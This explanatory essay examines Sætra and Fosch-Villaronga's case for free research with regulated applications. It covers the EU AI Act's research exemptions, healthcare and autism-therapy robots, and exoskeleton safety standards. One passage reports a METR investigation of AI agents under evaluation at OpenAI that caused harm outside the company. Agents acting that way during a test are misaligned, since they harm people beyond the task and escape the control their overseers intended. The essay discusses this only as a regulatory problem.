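Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga want scientists to work with people from other disciplines, but interdisciplinary teams seem to produce a shrinking share of the technical AI research on social questions. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) analysed 101,919 AI papers from an online repository, dated 2014 to 2024. They inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications and trained a classifier on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise ethical values, such as fairness, and social topics, such as healthcare or misinformation.

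Teams with social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists or medical researchers, wrote socially oriented sentences more often: an average of 20.9% of the sentences examined, compared with 7.8% for teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers. Their main research question concerned a social issue in 35% of papers, compared with 8% for the purely technical teams. Yet the technical teams' share of all socially oriented sentences rose from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024, while the share from the teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

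This could mean that computer scientists are increasingly doing alone what Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga think they should not do alone. But the classifier detects only whether a paper raises a social concern, not whether it handles the concern well. Markus and colleagues add that some of those counted as computer scientists may be computational social scientists, who use computing to study society. The study also leaves out other fields' journals. An ethicist who evaluates AI from outside, as the 2021 article recommends, might publish there and never join a technical team. The figures therefore show who writes about society in technical papers, but not whether anyone independent evaluates the results.

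### Research and use in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes research from use similarly to how Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga propose, though this does not mean they influenced the law. Two paragraphs of Article 2 set out the exemption for research.

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if they are developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university could therefore build and use a model to analyse its own experiments without falling under the Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system before it is placed on the market or put into service, which covers a company still working on a product. Other EU law still applies to this work, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

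The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the changes and shows none in Article 2(6) or 2(8), so both exemptions remain in force as described.

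The research exemption does not cover real-world testing, which has its own rules. A company may test a medical system on stored records under the exemption, but not on patients in a hospital. This limit is close to Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga's condition that experiments take place in a controlled environment. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* dates the start of the main framework for real-world testing, which covers high-risk systems, to 2 August 2026. The July amendment also inserted *Article 60a*, on real-world tests of AI in certain products already covered by their own EU safety laws.

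The exemption in Article 2(8) applies equally to universities and large technology companies. It ends when a company puts a system into service, including for its own use, but until then the Act does not regulate the company's research. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga want closer supervision of corporate research than the Act provides.

The Act also leaves gaps in regulating how AI is used, where Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga want governments to be strict. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would include many autonomous weapons, one of their main examples. The July amendment also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Leaving research free, as the EU has done, is easier to defend when rules are ready by the time the results reach the public.

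### Two events of 2026

In August 2026, the evaluation group METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had caused harm outside the company that year. Regulating only the application of research would not have prevented this, because the harm came from a test, not a product in use. Under the AI Act, much would depend on whether such a test counts as taking place in real-world conditions. A hospital trial clearly does, but this is less clear for a test whose effects unexpectedly spread beyond a company.

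The position in the 2021 article suits this case better than a simple division between research and use would, because Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga defend free research only in a controlled environment, which this evaluation lacked. A government could therefore regulate such tests and still accept their general defence of free research. It would have to act beforehand, for example by having someone outside the company check the safeguards. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga call for research ethics in private companies but do not propose a body to carry out such checks.

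The other event concerns knowledge that is dangerous in itself. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (carried by the news site Digg as *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they announced no pause. They had restricted access to the findings, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

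Regulating the application does little to help here. A law can forbid people to break into encrypted messages, but criminals and foreign governments will ignore it once they know how. The companies protected the public by keeping the method secret, which goes against the openness that Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga ask of science. Similar reasoning might justify the exception they make for dangerous viruses.

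The case also supports their warning that a society that stops research may lose the means to prevent other harms. The companies responded to the findings by bringing forward their own move to newer encryption standards. Without the research, they would not have known how urgent the move was, and a permanent ban would have left the weaknesses in place for someone else to find.

The 2021 scheme lets politicians set the boundaries of science. The intelligence agency is part of the government, but its request is not a rule that elected representatives have debated and passed. The companies judged the danger and decided what to publish, so they did some of the work the scheme assigns to ethicists and politicians. They had little choice, since someone had to decide before the public could know what the decision was about.

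### When an ethicist finds harm

In his later work, Sætra asks what ethicists should do after they have identified a harm. With Mark Coeckelbergh and John Danaher, who also write on the ethics of technology, he describes a problem of dirty hands. An ethicist who criticises a technology company may reach more people by using its platform, or change more by taking its money or a job there. But this can strengthen the company and make the ethicist less willing to challenge it. An ethicist who stays outside keeps their independence but may have no influence. The three recommend combining both strategies and argue that governments must balance the companies' power. Their concern for independence and their reliance on government are consistent with the 2021 article.

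In *To Post or Not to Post* (2025), Sætra distinguishes three kinds of AI ethics, using the social media platform X as his example. In descriptive ethics, ethicists report how the platform affects people or politics without judging the effects. In normative ethics, they judge whether the effects are good or bad. In action ethics, they also have a responsibility to act on what they find, perhaps by trying to reform the platform from within, or by leaving it and persuading users and advertisers to do the same. Sætra calls himself a hypocrite because he wrote about the ethicist's dilemma but kept using X until mid-2024.

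Sætra does not make action a professional duty for ethicists. Following the philosopher Richard Brandt, he distinguishes duties, which usually come with a role, from obligations, which a person must first accept. He also draws on the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss, who held that people who share the principles of his environmental philosophy have an obligation to help bring about the changes it requires. Sætra concludes that nobody can impose such an obligation on an ethicist who doesn't accept it. Society therefore cannot count on ethicists to prevent harm, and still needs the regulation demanded in the 2021 article.

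Action ethics is compatible with the main limit Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga place on ethicists, that they cannot mandate or enforce anything, because an ethicist who urges people to leave X can only try to persuade them. It is harder to reconcile with the rest of their 2021 article, where the ethicist's task is to evaluate and to inform politics, and where Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga say they are wary of political activism. In *To Post or Not to Post*, Sætra writes that fully objective research is impossible, even for someone who only wants to describe. This later view makes it harder to defend the 2021 article's assumption that scientists can suspend judgment, although that article already accepted that science contains values.

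The two positions conflict over the open letter against the Harrisburg paper on predicting criminality. The letter's signatories acted on their own judgment that the paper was harmful, which fits Sætra's later description of action ethics, yet in 2021 he and Fosch-Villaronga treated the campaign as the suppression of science. The two views can be reconciled if ethicists campaign against harmful products, such as a social media platform, but do no more than argue against research they dislike. Sætra does not make this distinction in his later article, where he approvingly cites Næss's view that researchers are responsible for how their employers use their results.

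## How do they apply these ideas to healthcare and robots?

A government that wants to regulate how people use a technology has to know what the technology changes. In August 2021, Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga addressed this problem for hospitals and care homes in their second joint article, *Healthcare Digitalisation and the Changing Nature of Work and Society*. The two cite their first article for the view that governments should actively regulate applications of AI and robotics without preventing foundational research.

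### Three levels of change

They examine each technology at the level of the individual, the organisation and society. A new machine can transform a nurse's day while barely changing the healthcare system, so anyone who looks at only one level may misjudge how much has changed.

They also distinguish substitutional from infrastructural change. In substitutional change, people use a technology to do existing tasks more efficiently within the same system. Infrastructural change alters the system itself, including which tasks need people, what education those people need and how companies organise their work. Electrical power and the combustion engine caused changes of this kind, which can also affect incomes and even where people live.

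They describe the individual level using an idea from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. A worker and a new tool, viewed as a single system, may achieve more than the worker did before. But from the worker's point of view, the tool has replaced one task with another, which may be better or worse.

Surgical robots show how effects can differ between the levels. Surgeons need new skills because they operate a machine and no longer touch the patient directly. In 2021 there was no standardised training in these skills. Surgeons depended on courses from the robot's manufacturer, and some learned the technique from YouTube videos. Patients may get more precise surgery, but they also face new dangers. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga cite 14 years of data from the US Food and Drug Administration, according to which a robot can shut down during an operation, drop broken or burnt parts into the patient,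 or give off sparks that burn tissue.

In the hospital, junior surgeons may master surgical robots sooner than their seniors, which could upset the usual order of prestige. The robots are so expensive that a hospital must perform many operations to justify buying one, so fewer surgeons may end up doing the same work. At the level of society, however, Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga find little change so far. Hospitals still need surgeons, and little suggests that traditionally trained surgeons cannot learn to use the robots.

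Their other main case is a social robot for people with dementia, such as Paro, which looks like a baby seal. If the robot keeps patients calm and content, one carer can look after more of them, which makes the care home more efficient. The effect on the carer depends on which tasks the machines take over. A robot that lifts patients spares the carer heavy work and leaves more time for conversation, while one that provides the company and therapy may leave the carer with the paperwork. The gain in efficiency could be the same in both cases, so a manager who counted only patients per carer would not notice that the job had become worse.

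For society, they expect the change to remain substitutional as long as existing staff can learn to work with the robots. They even suggest that replacing all human carers might be substitutional if it had no wider effects on matters such as education and employment. This condition seems hard to meet, since replacing every carer would remove a whole occupation. Still, the example shows that their two categories depend on a technology's consequences and not on how advanced it is.

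### Was the change mostly substitutional?

Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga conclude that most of the changes in healthcare were substitutional, and they doubt that AI and robotics amount to a "fourth industrial revolution". They compare the situation to driving towards a distant mountain, where the road markings rush past while the mountain hardly seems to move. They expect the sector to need a fairly stable number of people, but with different education and more responsibility for supervising machines.

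They had little data on jobs to support this because, as they acknowledge, nobody had yet collected comprehensive figures on whether robots were replacing healthcare workers. They relied instead on forecasts by the economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, which the BBC had turned into an online tool in 2015. The tool gave doctors a 2% risk of automation, care workers 39.9% and medical secretaries 85.1%. These forecasts are now a decade old. Even in 2021, Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga thought that such predictions overstated the danger, and observed that machines had not replaced radiographers as some had forecast. The paper they cite for this is about radiologists, the doctors who interpret the scans, but it supports the same point.

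The conclusion also depends on how much change counts as infrastructural, and they give no threshold. They count new educational requirements as a sign of infrastructural change, and they say that robotic surgery already alters what surgeons must know "rather drastically". They add that the demand for digital skills could eventually change the entire educational system. Someone could therefore accept all their observations and still call the change infrastructural.

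Their conclusion is about healthcare before general-purpose chatbots were widely used, so it cannot settle whether change is still mostly substitutional in 2026. Rapid adoption of new tools would not settle this either, since a hospital can adopt a tool quickly and keep the same staff doing the same jobs. Better evidence would be hospitals ending hiring for an occupation, merging several occupations into one, or starting to require a different degree.

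The distinction matters to them because they fear governments will overreact. They borrow the term "regulatory madness" from the French jurist Mireille Delmas-Marty for a rush of rules that hampers innovation without solving the problem. But they think substitutional change can still need regulation, as when a surgical robot burns a patient, even if society stays the same. They also expect automation to give manufacturers more power, and they want societies to decide what backup they require before staff forget how to work without the machines.

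This advice is sensible, but it gives legislators no way to distinguish a hasty rule from a timely one. Governments that wait until change is visible throughout society face the Collingridge dilemma.

### Robots that define normal behaviour

A robot can also affect people through the idea of normality built into it. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga examine this problem in *Normativity assumptions in the design and application of social robots for autistic children* (2022), written with Nordahl-Hansen and the health researcher Christine Dahl. Therapists use social robots with autistic children partly because a robot's behaviour is predictable and less intimidating than a person's. But designers have to decide how the robot should behave, and their decision may present one way of behaving as the right one.

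The robot may do this simply by portraying what its designers consider normal. Autistic children who behave differently may then stand out more from their peers and become aware that they are different.

Therapists may also use it to teach normal behaviour. Many programmes train autistic children to make eye contact, which many autistic people find very unpleasant. Some learn to hide their autistic traits, a habit called masking, which researchers have associated with anxiety, depression and suicidality. Sætra and colleagues point out that a therapist can present a behaviour as correct, or merely as useful for dealing with other people. Therapists who take the second approach still teach the skill, but without telling the child that their own way of behaving is wrong.

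Finally, a robot could use cameras and software that recognises faces, voices and emotions to detect behaviour that departs from the norm. Sætra and colleagues imagine a government that requires every kindergarten to have a robot for screening children. The robot records whether and how the children play with it. Each week the managers receive a report that flags children with "suspect behaviour", and they send those children to a professional for testing.

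Sætra and colleagues accept that such a scheme might find children who would benefit from help. They object that robot developers would be deciding what is normal, which they say "goes beyond democracy". This is a harder case for the division of labour than it first appears, because in the story an elected government may have ordered the robots. Even then, the developers would choose how unusual a child's behaviour must be before the software flags it. A low threshold would lead to unnecessary tests for many children, and a high one would miss children who need support. A toxicologist makes a similar choice when deciding whether a doubtful tissue sample shows a tumour. If politicians want to control the screening, they have to set or approve the threshold as well as approve the purchase.

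Sætra and colleagues consider several remedies from the literature on gender stereotypes in robots. Designers could explain their choices, make the robot neutral, or make it behave more like the autistic children it is meant to help. A neutral robot might be useless for teaching social skills, and sceptics could say the same of one that behaved like an autistic child. The researchers suggest that such a robot could also teach other children how to get along with autistic classmates, so that autistic children do not have to do all the adapting.

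Their main proposal is disclosive design, which they adapt from the philosopher Philip Brey's disclosive computer ethics. Designers would systematically examine the values and norms built into a product, then publish their findings and intentions in its documentation. The documentation for a robot that trains eye contact could explain why the designers consider eye contact desirable and which children might find the training distressing. Therapists and parents could then make a better-informed decision about whether to use the robot.

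Although this seems to give designers the work of ethicists, it is compatible with the first article's view that scientists should not do that work alone, as long as the designers' analysis is only the start. Designers know what they intended, and once they publish it, ethicists can evaluate it and politicians can decide whether the product needs rules. Designing a therapy robot is also closer to application than to basic research, so the demand does not restrict what scientists may study.

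Designers cannot disclose an assumption they have not noticed, and Sætra and colleagues warn that designers with similar backgrounds tend to share the same biases. They want autistic people or their representatives to take part in decisions about how robots model social behaviour, which would help with this problem. A company could also publish a flattering analysis of its own product, a form of ethics washing. A government could reduce this risk by requiring the documentation and having independent ethicists check it. Sætra and colleagues based disclosive design on their expertise and a review of the literature, and did not test whether it leads to better robots.

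### Regulating in repeated steps

The first article left open how a government can act promptly when a technology leaves the laboratory. Fosch-Villaronga had already worked on this question with the legal scholar Michiel Heldeweg in *"Regulation, I presume?" said the robot* (2018). They argue that developers and regulators lack a formal way to exchange what they know. They propose a cycle in which developers assess a robot's legal and ethical impact beforehand, and regulators later evaluate the rules and revise them based on the evidence. They warn that a coordinating agency could be ineffective without this formal exchange.

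Seven years later, Fosch-Villaronga, Shaffique and colleagues (2025), in *Science for Robot Policy*, developed the idea into a five-step model. Researchers identify the law that applies to a robot, look for risks that law does not cover, test those risks, organise the data, and present it to policymakers in a form they can use. The model is meant for service robots, which work near people outside factories.

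An exoskeleton that stops suddenly is an example of how this could work. The exoskeleton here is a motorised frame that a person wears to help them walk. The relevant rules include ISO 13482:2014, a safety standard for personal care robots from the International Organization for Standardization. Manufacturers do not have to follow it, but they have a strong reason to, because EU law presumes that a robot built to the standard complies with the Machinery Directive.

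Calleja, Drukarch and Fosch-Villaronga (2022), in *Harnessing robot experimentation to optimize the regulatory framing of emerging robot technologies*, identified a gap in the standard. It requires a manual emergency stop and, when the manufacturer's risk assessment calls for one, a protective stop, which can be automatic. But it does not specify when a protective stop should start. If a stop cuts the motors while the wearer is climbing stairs, it could cause a fall. On some exoskeletons the emergency stop is at the back, where another person may reach it more easily than the wearer.

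The third step is to test the risk. The 2025 model starts with computer simulations, followed by testing zones that reproduce particular conditions under control. Researchers then observe the robot in living labs, where people use it in everyday settings, and finally on the market. Each stage is less controlled but more realistic than the one before. The humanoid robot Pepper, for example, usually works well in controlled conditions, but after a while in a crowd it struggles to recognise speech because its fan is next to its microphones.

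For the exoskeleton, Calleja and colleagues used a testing zone. Their project, PROPELLING, had access to the facilities of EUROBENCH, an EU-funded programme for measuring robot performance. They designed tests on stairs and slopes to find out when a protective stop makes the wearer unstable. The measurements include stride timing, step length and width, and the wearer's margin of stability.

The four volunteers in the first week of experiments were a young woman, a young man, a middle-aged man and an older man with a health condition. None had used such an exoskeleton before. The group was more varied than one made up only of young men, but one woman cannot represent women in general. Everyone except the older man was healthy, whereas many people who need an exoskeleton have difficulty walking without it. Calleja and colleagues acknowledge that their resources limited how much information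 they could gather, and they want to compare their data with results from other projects.

Controlled tests can also miss the dangers they are meant to detect. Calleja and colleagues cite a 2017 review of exoskeleton research, which found that many studies had inferred there was no risk of falling because nobody fell. An overhead harness may have prevented the falls. A person at home has no harness, so a good result in a testing zone justifies moving on to more realistic trials but does not yet justify declaring the device safe.

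In the fourth step, researchers would sort the data, for instance by type of user and type of failure, and compare the results with safety thresholds. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues report a finding from PROPELLING that abrupt stops on stairs and slopes could create a risk of falling. They don't give the measurements, so it is difficult to judge how large the risk is or which users face it.

The last step requires what they call knowledge brokers, people who understand both the research and the policy process. A broker would turn the finding into a proposal that a standards committee could adopt. The PROPELLING researchers concluded that the standard needed clearer guidance on when and how an exoskeleton should stop. They also proposed revisions, including more guidance on designing for people with different bodies.

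### From a proposal to a revised standard

ISO has been revising the standard, and some of the changes concern the same problems. The 2024 draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has a new chapter on wearable robots that covers hazards from a loss of power or a shutdown. It also covers instability after a collision, another gap that Calleja and colleagues identified.

This does not show that their research caused the changes. The British standards body BSI says the standard was revised because people had little practical experience with service robots in 2014, and the market had since grown and split into many types of robot, each with its own hazards. Engineers could also have recognised the danger of a sudden shutdown without the experiments. Fosch-Villaronga's team belongs to the ISO working group on service robot safety, so it has a way to influence the text. But CORDIS's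 *Towards Evidence-based Policies for Safe and Sound Robots*, a progress report in the EU's database of research projects, claims only that the team's findings are "positioned to inform" a future revision.

The revision was also slow. ISO's members voted on the draft between August and November 2024, and the Serbian standards body ISS says the final draft was registered on 24 July 2025. In June 2026, ISO's project page, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, still described the text as a final draft awaiting approval. The edition it would replace dates from 2014, and twelve years is a long time in a field that changes as quickly as robotics. Better evidence would not by itself make a committee work faster.

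Even the new edition may not protect everyone who wears an exoskeleton. The 2024 draft excludes medical devices, but it covers a robot with several intended uses if one of them is within its scope. A device that helps a patient relearn to walk could therefore come under different rules from a similar device used at home.

In an earlier project called LIAISON, Fosch-Villaronga and other researchers used surveys, interviews and workshops to ask developers about the safety standards for personal care, rehabilitation and farming robots. Many developers had trouble working out which rules applied, especially to assistive robots that could also count as medical devices. The project is good evidence that developers know about gaps that regulators may miss, but it does not show that regulators will act on what developers tell them.

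Using ISO standards also raises a problem for the division of labour between science, ethics and politics. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues acknowledge that standard-setting tends to serve industry and often leaves out the people who use the products. If private committees decide how much risk is acceptable, they do work that Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga assign to elected politicians. This objection is partly answered by the 2024 draft, which according to its own text was prepared under a request from the European Commission. That arrangement resembles the delegated authority that the first article allows, but it does not ensure that patients have a say in the result.

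The LIAISON and PROPELLING projects tried out parts of the five-step model before Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues presented it as a whole. They call these projects a validation, but no project has yet taken a robot through all five steps and measured whether the resulting rule made people safer. SAFE and SOUND, a project funded by the European Research Council that runs from 2023 to 2028, is meant to do this. It concentrates on leg exoskeletons and socially assistive robots, according to Leiden University's *SAFE and SOUND*. CORDIS reports that by November 2025 the team had developed the model, reviewed the definitions in the ISO standard and mapped gaps in regulation, but was still preparing its robot tests.

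Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues plan to judge the model by consulting the people affected, counting publications and citations, and seeing whether other researchers can apply it to other robots. Citations would indicate academic interest in the model, but not whether it prevents injuries. A fall in accidents after a rule changed would be better evidence. Regulators would need reliable accident reports to detect such a fall, but Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues expect companies to under-report while reporting is voluntary and could expose them to liability.
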